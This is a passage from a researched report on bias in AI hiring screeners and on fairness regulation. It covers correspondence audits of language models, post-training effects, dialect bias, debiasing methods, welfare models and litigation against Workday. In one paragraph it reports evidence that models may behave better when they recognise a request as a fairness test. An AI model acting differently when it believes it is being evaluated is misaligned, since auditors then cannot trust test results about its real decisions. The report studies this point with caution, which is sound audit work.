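Amsterdam's model learned from past investigations, and most of the other systems in the earlier sections also learned from past decisions of the kind they were built to make. A large language model that screens job applicants usually hasn't been trained on such decisions. An employer gives it a job description, a résumé and an instruction, such as to answer yes or no, and the model applies associations it learned from other data.

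Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, they fit a model to predict the next word in a large collection of text, much of it from the web. The result, called a base model, may link certain names with certain jobs because the text does. In post-training, they train the base model further on example answers, people's preferences between answers, and written rules. This can weaken a bias that came from the text, or reverse it so that the model favours the other group.

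### Swapping the names

Researchers can measure such a bias with a correspondence audit, without knowing how a model works. For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and wrote four pairs of fictional applicant profiles for each. The profiles in each pair differed only in the name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. Fourteen models, released between May 2023 and April 2026, read one profile at a time and decided whether to offer a phone interview.

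GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted only the white-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. Over 24,024 pairs, that is a gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Of the 13 later models, four showed no clear gap and nine favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, although two of those nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested for a gender gap favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

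The human benchmark comes from the field experiment mentioned in the section on pymetrics, Kline, Rose and Walters's *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*. Companies contacted 24 percent of the invented applicants, and a distinctively Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues compare their results with a figure of 1.6 points, but GPT-3.5-turbo's gap is practically the same as the experiment's main estimate of 2.1 points.

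The most discriminatory fifth of the employers accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost to discrimination, so an applicant could often do better by applying elsewhere. Finding an employer who treats them better is harder if many employers use the same model to screen applicants.

A small average gap can also hide many decisions that depend on a name. Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the gap of 3.01 points, gave the two applicants different answers in 15 percent of pairs (3,643). The gap implies that about 2,180 of these decisions favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one. Most of these differences cancel out in the average, but each still affects an individual applicant.

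Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training explain the reversal after 2023. Their data cannot test this, because they include only one model from the earlier period, GPT-3.5-turbo, and the newer models also differ from it in size and training text. GPT-3.5-turbo had also been through post-training, so the study compares older and newer versions of post-training rather than models with and without it.

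### Before and after post-training

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) also considers whether post-training overcorrects. Across six models and three tasks, all 22 gender biases it detected favoured women. The paper notes that a clean test would compare a base model with its post-trained version. Two other studies from 2026 made this comparison, each with ten pairs of models.

*AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) stated each candidate's sex, race and disability outright. The table shows how much more or less often the models selected each group than otherwise identical candidates. These figures are reconstructed from the changes the paper reports.

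| Group | Base models | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +2% | +10% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% |

In the correspondence experiments that Wang and colleagues use as a benchmark, employers gave Black applicants 32 percent fewer positive responses than white applicants. The base models did not reproduce this discrimination, but they also hardly responded to qualifications, and they could not discriminate much while choosing almost at random.

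Post-training multiplied the advantages of women and Black candidates by about five and the penalty for disability by about 2.5. It also multiplied the weight on every qualification by between 3.4 and 4.5. Relative to qualifications, race and sex therefore became only somewhat more important, and disability somewhat less. Much of the apparent increase in bias may come from the models starting to respond to the content of a profile at all.

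Wang and colleagues link the different result for disability to the post-training data of Olmo 3, which its developer has made public. In the safety portion of that data, content supporting equality for disabled people was 34 percent less common than similar content for gender and 40 percent less common than for race. The researchers did not retrain the model with more such content, so this is only a plausible explanation.

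The other study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), found a smaller effect on race. Models chose between two applicants, whose names indicated race and sex and whose graduation years indicated age. The base versions of Gemma 3 and Granite 4 chose Black applicants about 7 points less often than white ones. After post-training, the gaps were −0.2 and +1.0 points. These results are consistent with the models inheriting a bias from text and post-training removing it. In the other eight pairs of base and post-trained models, however, post-training made almost no difference to the racial gap on average. Names may be a weaker signal of race than the explicit statements in Wang and colleagues' profiles.

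Post-training also introduced a bias against older applicants. It made eight of the ten models less likely to choose them, and the average fall across all ten was 3.6 points. Granite 4 went from no age gap to one of 10 points. Human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment contacted applicants over 40 only 0.6 points less often. Part of the models' penalty may not be for age itself, because the older applicants they assessed had earlier graduation years but the same work history as the younger ones, and so had had more years to achieve the same things.

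In June 2026, according to Gao and colleagues, a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminate against older workers, women and Black applicants.

Post-training can also change how often a model portrays workers as women without removing its stereotypes about which jobs women do. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) had models write about workers whose sex the request did not mention. After the final stage of post-training, the odds that a model made the worker a woman were 3.14 times those of the base model. The increase occurred across occupations, but the base model's stereotypes persisted.

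### Dialect

Dialect, like a name, can signal a person's race. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 language models, including GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked about the writers without mentioning race. The models matched the writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs.

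Hofmann and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback reduced bias by comparing GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. They used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate how favorable the adjectives were that each model linked most strongly with African Americans. The average rose from −0.2 for GPT-3 to 1.0 for GPT-3.5 when the prompt named the group, but only from −1.1 to −1.0 when dialect alone indicated race.

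Those models are now old, but later ones show a similar split. Törnberg (2026), in *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models judged the subject of a text hireable 3.1 percentage points more often when the subject had a Black name. Rewriting a text in African American English lowered that rate by 30.5 points, a statistically significant drop for 14 of the models.

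Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias auditors can most easily find. The dialect result comes from only 15 pairs of short introductions, and few people write a résumé in dialect. The result therefore matters most where a model reads informal writing, such as a chat interview or an applicant's social media posts.

Both pretraining and post-training may contribute to dialect bias. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the filters developers use to clean web text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 percent of the documents in major datasets. It also reports that reward models, which score answers during post-training, often give lower scores to answers in the dialect. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found larger gaps between dialects when models compared two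 texts directly, as they would when ranking applicants. Telling the models which dialect they were reading often made the bias worse.

### An audit that found no bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested whether an audit's result is determined by how the auditor asks the question. An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some of them when they ranked requests side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 pairs of first and last names.

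They planned 36 comparisons by race and sex, and none was significant after correction for multiple testing. How much this excludes depends on the task:

| Task | What the results say about a Black–white gap or a ranking penalty |
|---|---|
| Hiring, yes or no | Average gap of 0.2 points, with a margin of error that stays within half a point of zero |
| Hiring, ranking four people | Any penalty is smaller than 0.052 of a place |
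| Lending, ranking | The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.132 of a place |
| Triage, ranking | The test could reliably detect only effects of at least 0.232 of a place |

The yes-or-no result rules out an average gap as large as the human employers' 2.1 points. The new results also rule out a ranking penalty as large as the charity study's largest, 0.067 of a place, in hiring but not in lending or triage. The hiring result depends on 12,000 ranked applications that Vohra and Ravikiran added after seeing their first result. All these figures are averages over five models and are weaker evidence about any one of them.

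Vohra and Ravikiran's study conflicts with Gao and colleagues' less than its headline suggests. Before correction, it also found slightly higher ratings for Black names in hiring, by 0.047 on a five-point scale. For Qwen3.5, which both studies tested, Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 percentage points in favour of Black names. Vohra and Ravikiran found one of 0.03 standard deviations, which is 1.5 percentage points if the model accepts half of all applicants. Both results are consistent with a small bias that only the larger sample can distinguish from zero.

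The order of the list mattered at least as much as any group difference. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 of a place, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects is uncertain. An employer can deal with the order effect by shuffling the list and asking the model again, but this does not work for a bias tied to names.

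Models may also behave better when they identify a request as a test. When four applications were identical except for names associated with different races, the models ranked them all equal. When later prompted to state the purpose of the request, they described 89 percent of such lists as tests of fairness or bias. But they also ranked applicants equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical content. When the applicants differed in quality as well as name, the models identified a fairness test only 2 percent of the time, and for single applications they never did. Recognition is therefore unlikely to explain Gao and colleagues' results, since their models also read one application at a time.

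### Interviews and pay

Other recent audits disagree, partly because they measure different decisions. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found little or no bias by name, including by Indian caste surname, in four models. They too found that the order of two résumés affected which one the models chose.

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each with a male and a female version. Each model played two roles, a regular recruiter and a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was 0.98 to 2.82 percent higher for men.

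The two versions also described men and women differently, using words such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When Keita and colleagues made the descriptions identical, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one acting as a senior expert. The original gap was therefore a response to both sex and the wording of the descriptions.

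A model can favour women in one decision and men in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found that they were 14 percent more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same résumé, but most of them recommended paying her less. An auditor who checked only interviews or job offers would have missed the pay gap, much as approval rates hid the more expensive loans in the mortgage study.

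### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest way to try to make a model fairer is to change its prompt. Gerszberg and colleagues added a line about diversity, equity and inclusion, asked the model for reasons, or did both. Neither instruction reliably reduced bias, and asking for reasons also lowered the share of candidates hired by 15 to 40 percent.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) shows why such instructions may work better in tests than in use. Simple anti-bias prompts had worked in earlier, controlled tests but failed when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name, a description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percent between groups. Keita and colleagues note that these gaps favoured Black and female candidates.

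The same study then altered the models' internal calculations. A language model turns a résumé into long lists of numbers, and some combinations of those numbers vary with the race or sex that a name suggests. The study identified these combinations using a simple artificial dataset and neutralised them while the models ran. For example, if one combination averages 3 for résumés with Black names and 1 for those with white names, the edit sets it to the same value, say 2, for every résumé and leaves the rest of the calculation alone.

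This method typically reduced the gaps to under 1 percent, and always to under 2.5 percent, while largely preserving the models' performance. A gap of 2.5 percent would still be about as large as the one among human employers. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of a commercial service don't normally have.

An employer could instead delete names from résumés before the model reads them, but proxies such as memberships and writing style would remain. For dialect, *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tries activation steering, which also changes a model's internal numbers while it runs.

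### Whether the screener finds good candidates

A correspondence audit uses identical résumés, so an employer would lose nothing by choosing either applicant. As in the first section's example with a fixed number of places, bias reduces total output only if it puts a weaker applicant ahead of a better one. Wang and colleagues found that being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education, and being Black helped about as much as an extra eight months.

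*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models choose well between two résumés when one is known to be better. The better candidate has all of the other's relevant qualifications and one, two or three more. The table shows how often six of the nine models chose the better candidate. It gives ranges because two different models wrote the résumés.

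| Model | One qualification apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

For most models, nearly all the errors were refusals to choose. Llama 3.3 70B was seldom wrong when it did choose, so it would be usable if a person reviewed the cases it left open. Llama 3.1 8B picked the weaker candidate in about two-thirds of its errors. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the larger and newer ones did better, so current models may well score higher. But the pairs were easier to judge than real applicants, who usually have different strengths. On real résumés from an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by an average of 9 percentage points.

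When the models had to choose between two equally qualified candidates, they picked white men least often overall, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Claude Sonnet 4 was the most accurate but still selected groups at unequal rates. Castleman and colleagues therefore treat validity and fairness as properties that need separate tests.

*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) tested screeners on résumés that presented the same competence in different ways. The screeners that judged competence best were not necessarily the ones whose decisions changed least. Simple keyword matching changed only 4 or 5 percent of its decisions, but according to the paper, this doesn't make it a better screener.

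A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy can matter compared with bias. One Black and one white applicant compete for each of 100 jobs. In every pair, one applicant has a 0.8 chance of doing well and the other has a 0.4 chance. The stronger applicant is Black in half of the pairs.

| Screener | Black applicants hired | Successes, Black / white | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 60.0 |
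| Finds the stronger applicant 90% of the time if white, 86% if Black | 48 | 36.4 / 38.8 | 75.2 |
| Finds the stronger applicant 90% of the time in both groups | 50 | 38.0 / 38.0 | 76.0 |

The coin toss would pass any audit based on names, yet it produces 15 fewer successes than the biased screener. Even Black applicants have more successes under the biased screener, although fewer of them get jobs. Removing the screener's bias adds only 0.8 successes in total, but Black applicants have 1.6 more and white applicants have 0.8 fewer.

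Bone and colleagues measured the share of applicants whom at least nine of their ten models rejected in favour of a rival. This share rose from 5.6 percent with the base models to 17.3 percent after post-training. They treat the increase as a risk to people at the margin, but better judgement could explain it, as with the repeated rejections at pymetrics, since ten perfect screeners would all reject the weaker applicant in each pair. Better judgement less easily explains the difference by age. After post-training, 20.1 percent of the older applicants were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5 percent of the younger ones, although both groups had the same skills and work histories.

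## A proposal to leave training alone and regulate the decision

Editing a language model's internals, reweighting Amsterdam's records and constraining pymetrics' models were attempts to build fairness into the prediction. Rambachan and colleagues argue against this. They say a decision-maker who wants more equal results should train the most accurate model possible, using every informative input, and then change the cut-offs. Where private firms make the decisions and some may discriminate, they argue that a regulator should require the firms to disclose everything and otherwise leave training alone.

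### A planner who cares about equality

Suppose a planner, such as a public employer, has places for only a share C of the population. She wants to maximise the welfare sum from the first section, in which outcomes in group *g* have the weight ψ(g). The limit on places is

Σ t(g, x) · P(g, x) ≤ C

where, as before, t is the chance of selection and P the share of the population.

The planner doesn't know the true outcomes, so she uses her best estimate of the average for each kind of person. Giving a place to someone in group *g* with characteristics *x* adds ψ(g) times that estimate to expected welfare. If anyone she selected adds less than someone she rejected, swapping the two raises welfare. Her best policy therefore ranks everyone by weight times estimate and takes people from the top until the places run out. If the last person selected adds τ, the rule is to select anyone whose estimate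 is at least

τ / ψ(g)

Giving a group more weight lowers its cut-off. The weight does not affect the estimate, which is only a best guess about how well people would do.

The planner also gains nothing by hiding an input from the model. She can still make any choice with the input that she could have made without it, so the extra information cannot make her choices worse on average. This is also true of group membership, which may help her interpret the other inputs.

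Suppose group A has 50 applicants with a 0.9 chance of success, 20 with 0.7 and 30 with 0.5. Group B has 30 with 0.8, 20 with 0.6 and 50 with 0.4. There are 100 places, and the planner values a success in B 1.25 times as much as one in A.

| Policy | Places, A / B | Successes, A / B | Total | Weighted welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cut-off for both groups | 70 / 30 | 59 / 24 | 83 | 89 |
| Cut-offs of 0.72 for A and 0.576 for B | 50 / 50 | 45 / 36 | 81 | 90 |
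| Best policy after removing an exam result | 70 / 30 | 56.6 / 24 | 80.6 | 86.6 |

In the last row, the planner has deleted an exam result because B applicants do worse on it. The exam separated the middle applicants in each group from the weakest. Without it, she sees 50 A applicants with an average chance of 0.58 and 70 B applicants with an average of 0.46, or 0.57 after weighting. She therefore gives the last 20 places to A applicants and rejects the B applicants whom the lower cut-off would have admitted had she kept the exam.

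### How much the planner must know about the labels

According to Rambachan and colleagues, a biased label, such as the performance reviews in the first section, does not change this advice. If the reviews understate every B applicant's chances by 0.3, the model predicts 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three types in B. The planner adds 0.3 back and selects the same 50 people. She should ignore the records only if she believes the label carries no information about the true outcome. Even a label that tends to be high when the outcome is poor would be useful, as long as she knew about this pattern.

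The planner has to know how much to add back. If she adds less than 0.26 rather than the full 0.3, the 20 middle applicants in B lose their places to A. She cannot learn the size of the error from the biased records alone, so she needs other evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues had such evidence in patients' laboratory results. Amsterdam had nothing comparable, so it could not tell whether the difference between its groups was real.

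The theorem therefore supports using biased records only when nothing better exists, and a better label was available for the health score.

### Firms that may discriminate

Most employers and lenders are private, and in the second part of the model some of them discriminate out of prejudice. The regulator weighs the groups equally and wants every firm to decide as an unprejudiced one would. It can only regulate which characteristics firms may use.

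If the regulator bans the use of group membership, a firm that values B workers' output at half its worth can still use the district where applicants live, even though the district has no effect on output.

| Applicants | Output | Share in B | Value to the prejudiced firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| High exam score, north | 10 | 80% | 6.0 |
| High exam score, south | 10 | 10% | 9.5 |
| Low exam score, north | 8 | 90% | 4.4 |
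| Low exam score, south | 8 | 20% | 7.2 |

The firm prefers low scorers from the south to high scorers from the north, although it expects the southerners to produce less. The regulator could ban the use of districts too, but at another firm the district might predict output, and a ban would make that firm's choices worse. Rambachan and colleagues call this the flexibility trade-off. Under mild conditions, it always leaves some discrimination in place.

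A regulator can inspect an algorithm. If the firm must disclose its data, training procedure and decision rule, the regulator can check that the district adds nothing to the prediction and allow the firm to use only the exam. Suppose 20 of every 100 high scorers and 60 of every 100 low scorers live in the north. Then 24 percent of high scorers and 62 percent of low scorers are in B. The prejudiced firm values high scorers at 8.8 and low scorers at 5.5, so it now ranks applicants in the same order as an unprejudiced firm would.

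Disclosing only the decision rule is not enough, because the regulator would see that the firm uses the district but not whether it does so to predict output or to keep B applicants out.

"No discrimination" has a narrow meaning here. Firms still hire fewer people from B, because fewer of them have high scores, and this regulator does not aim to go further. The two halves of the paper also make opposite recommendations about group membership. The planner uses it to set her cut-offs, while firms may not use it at all. That ban has no downside in this model, because people with the same relevant characteristics do equally well in both groups.

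The result also holds only if the characteristics that predict low output are more common in B. Suppose instead that people who speak a second language produce 9 and others produce 8, and that 80 percent of the speakers but only 20 percent of the others are in B. The prejudiced firm values the speakers at 5.4 and the others at 7.2, so it prefers the others, even though language predicts output accurately. Banning inputs cannot fix this. The regulator would have to order firms to rank people by predicted output. That requires a stronger power than the model gives it, though full disclosure would make the order easy to enforce.

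### Constraints that can hurt both groups

Rambachan and colleagues' planner gives positive weight to both groups' successes, and so would never choose a policy that leaves both groups with fewer successes than another available policy. A fairness constraint does not provide the same guarantee. Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, prove that tightening a constraint can reduce the share of favourable decisions in both groups and also make the developer worse off.

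In an invented example, a lender uses one rule for everyone and knows only whether a file is good or poor. In group A, 60 of 100 people have good files, and in group B, 40 of 100 do. Each loan on a good file earns 1, and each loan on a poor file loses 2. Without a constraint, the lender approves only the good files and earns 100.

A rule now limits the gap in approval rates to 10 percentage points. The lender could comply by approving all of the good files and half of the poor ones, which would give approval rates of 80 and 70 percent but wipe out its profit. It earns more by approving only half of the good files, chosen at random, which gives rates of 30 and 20 percent and a profit of 50. This halves the gap, but it also halves the number of loans each group receives.

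Hu and Chen studied a classifier that separates people with a straight boundary, under a constraint that limits how closely group membership may vary with distance from the boundary. Over some ranges, tightening the constraint changes nobody's decision and only increases the developer's loss. At certain points, it changes someone's decision, for better or worse. On the Adult income dataset, the shares of women and men who received favourable decisions rose and fell irregularly as the constraint tightened, and some stricter settings were worse for both groups.

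Their measure counts every favourable decision as a benefit. This suits job offers better than loans, because the work on delayed effects showed that borrowers who would default may be better off without a loan. Even so, *Designing Equitable Algorithms* also argues that popular constraints often worsen outcomes for marginalised people and can leave all groups worse off.

### When people respond to the rule

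The discussion so far has treated each applicant's prospects as fixed. But a cut-off can change those prospects if people decide whether to study or train partly based on their chances of meeting it. *Comparing Fairness Criteria Based on Social Outcome* (Komiyama and Shimao, 2018) models this effect, building on earlier work by the economists Coate and Loury.

An applicant in the model invests in skills if the cost is below

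ω × (chance of acceptance if qualified − chance if unqualified)

where ω is the value of being accepted. Suppose ω is 10 and costs are spread evenly between 0 and 10. An employer accepts 80 percent of qualified people in group A and 20 percent of the unqualified, so the gain from investing is 6 and 60 percent of A invest. Believing that few people in B are qualified, it sets them a stricter test, which 40 percent of the qualified and 5 percent of the unqualified pass. The gain is now 3.5, and 35 percent of B invest. The employer's low opinion of B helps to make itself true, even if the groups began alike.

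Leniency can also weaken the incentive to invest. If the employer accepts 95 percent of qualified B applicants and 60 percent of unqualified ones, the gain from investing is again 3.5. A planner who lowers B's cut-off out of concern for equality could therefore reduce the number of qualified people in B, an effect that Rambachan and colleagues' model cannot capture.

Equalized odds removes the difference in incentives because it makes both of these chances equal across the two groups. Ignoring group membership, or requiring equal selection rates, can leave the difference in place. But when Komiyama and Shimao applied the model to real data, all three policies tended to lower total welfare compared with no constraint, and equalized odds lowered it most. A planner would have to decide whether equal incentives were worth the loss of welfare.

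### Who chooses the goal

Rambachan and colleagues assume that everyone agrees on the outcome, and they cite the health score as a case where people did not. The regulation result depends heavily on this assumption. A prejudiced firm that is allowed to choose its own outcome can pick one on which B applicants do badly, such as managers' ratings of cultural fit. An audit would then confirm that every input predicts that outcome.

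Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, extend this objection. Under many definitions of fairness, an employer that predicts profit perfectly and hires whoever is profitable counts as fair. Any inequality that the employer's idea of merit justifies is acceptable under these definitions, which also leave out inequality outside the algorithm and within each group.

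To illustrate, Kasy and Abebe used data on COMPAS, a commercial score that predicts whether American defendants will reoffend. They compared the actual scores with two alternatives. One lowered Black defendants' scores by a point and raised white defendants' by a point. The other gave the highest score to everyone who reoffended within two years and the lowest to everyone else. They estimated how long defendants would spend in jail under each set of scores.

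| Scores | Reoffended, among those scoring above 4, Black / white | Average days in jail, Black / white | Spread of the middle half, in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 |
| Actual | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 |
| Perfect prediction | 100% / 100% | 65.9 / 42.9 | 59.9 |

The first column measures fairness by whether high scores mean the same thing in both groups. Each row is fairer by this measure than the one above, yet the spread of jail time grows. Kasy and Abebe write that inequality between the races also grows at each step, but in their figures the racial gap rises from 12 to 23.5 days when the adjustment ends and then stays at about 23. Perfect prediction gives everyone an extreme score, which may explain part of its wider spread. The estimates of jail time also assume that scores were as good as random among defendants with the same recorded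 characteristics.

The welfare approach can address some of this criticism. Rambachan and colleagues note that the weights may depend on characteristics other than group, in which case the cut-offs also vary with those characteristics. A planner could give poor members of B more weight than rich ones.

It is harder to say who sets the weights. Hu and Chen, as well as Kasy and Abebe, show how to infer from decisions the weights that would justify them. In the planner's example, taking A applicants with a 0.7 chance of success ahead of B applicants with a 0.6 chance makes sense only if a success in B counts for less than 1.17 times a success in A. Kasy and Abebe treat these inferred weights as one measure of people's social power. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, goes further and argues that an algorithm's statistical properties have at best an unclear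 relationship with what happens to people, so critics should examine the organisations and politics around it.

### What limited data do to the planner's intentions

Rambachan and colleagues assume that an audit reveals the true relationship between characteristics and outcomes. But regulators and firms have only a finite number of records, often with fewer from one group. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study how these limits matter when one model has to serve two groups.

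The planner chooses how much weight to put on each group's prediction errors. She could find the model that fits her choice exactly if she had unlimited data, but with limited data she can only approximate it, and the approximation may affect the groups' errors unequally. Suppose the ideal model has an average error of 10 in both groups and the estimated one has errors of 13 and 9. With equal weights, the average has risen only from 10 to 11, but one group's error is up by 3 and the other's is down by 1, so the planner has in effect applied weights she didn't choose.

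The best way to collect data depends on how different the groups are. If the same characteristics predict the outcome in much the same way in both groups, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting more records from the group that has more weight and more varied characteristics. If the relationships differ greatly and the distribution of characteristics is not already known, they recommend sampling the groups about evenly. Their proofs cover linear models, but they find similar effects in an extension to other models, including logistic regression. So even when training is left alone, deciding whose records to collect is a choice about fairness.

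### The law in December 2026

American firms probably could not adopt the planner's separate cut-offs. Fallah and colleagues note that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lending decisions based on race or sex, and that lawyers commonly read it as ruling out different models for different groups. Title VII discourages such models in hiring.

Such a ban also weakens the case for leaving training alone. A planner who must apply one cut-off and cannot use group membership can favour B only by giving extra credit for characteristics common in B. This reverses what the prejudiced firm did with districts, and it puts the preference for equality into the score.

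American law has traditionally combined a ban on treating groups differently with liability for disparate impact. In Rambachan and colleagues' model, something like this combination is the best option for a regulator that cannot see how firms make predictions. The ban alone gives a prejudiced firm a reason to use every characteristic that reveals group membership, and liability for disparate impact catches some of the resulting disparities.

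Federal agencies have been giving up the impact test. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directed them to make disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to drop disparate impact from its rules implementing the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The health department and the EEOC took the steps described in earlier sections. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) reports a federal memo from June 2026 arguing that disparate-impact enforcement contradicts Title VII.

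Private lawsuits continue, and the largest is against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in 2023 after more than 100 rejections from employers that used its software. Dorrian's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports that Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, so the case rests mostly on disparate impact.

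On 22 June 2026 Lin refused to dismiss most of the remaining claims. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, explains that applicants outside California can rely on the state's discrimination law because Workday allegedly directed the screening from its headquarters there. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. In July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on the federal age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. No court has yet found that the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its technology considers only job qualifications.

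That defence raises the problem the regulator faces in the model. An employment gap may predict performance, or it may mainly identify people who have been ill, and nobody can tell which without the data. In May, a magistrate judge ruled that Workday need not hand over its bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that attorney-client privilege protected the data because the company's lawyers had curated them and used the results. The order doesn't necessarily shield Workday's training data or model. But a firm that tests its software through its lawyers may be able to keep the results from the people suing it, so full disclosure would require legislation.

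The European Union's AI Act comes closer to such a law. It gives supervisory authorities access to the data behind high-risk systems and, in some circumstances, to their source code. These systems include many used in hiring, credit and welfare. The Act also lets their developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. This helps developers measure a disparity, but it does not authorise different cut-offs for different ethnic groups, which must still satisfy discrimination law. According to the National Law Review, an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.
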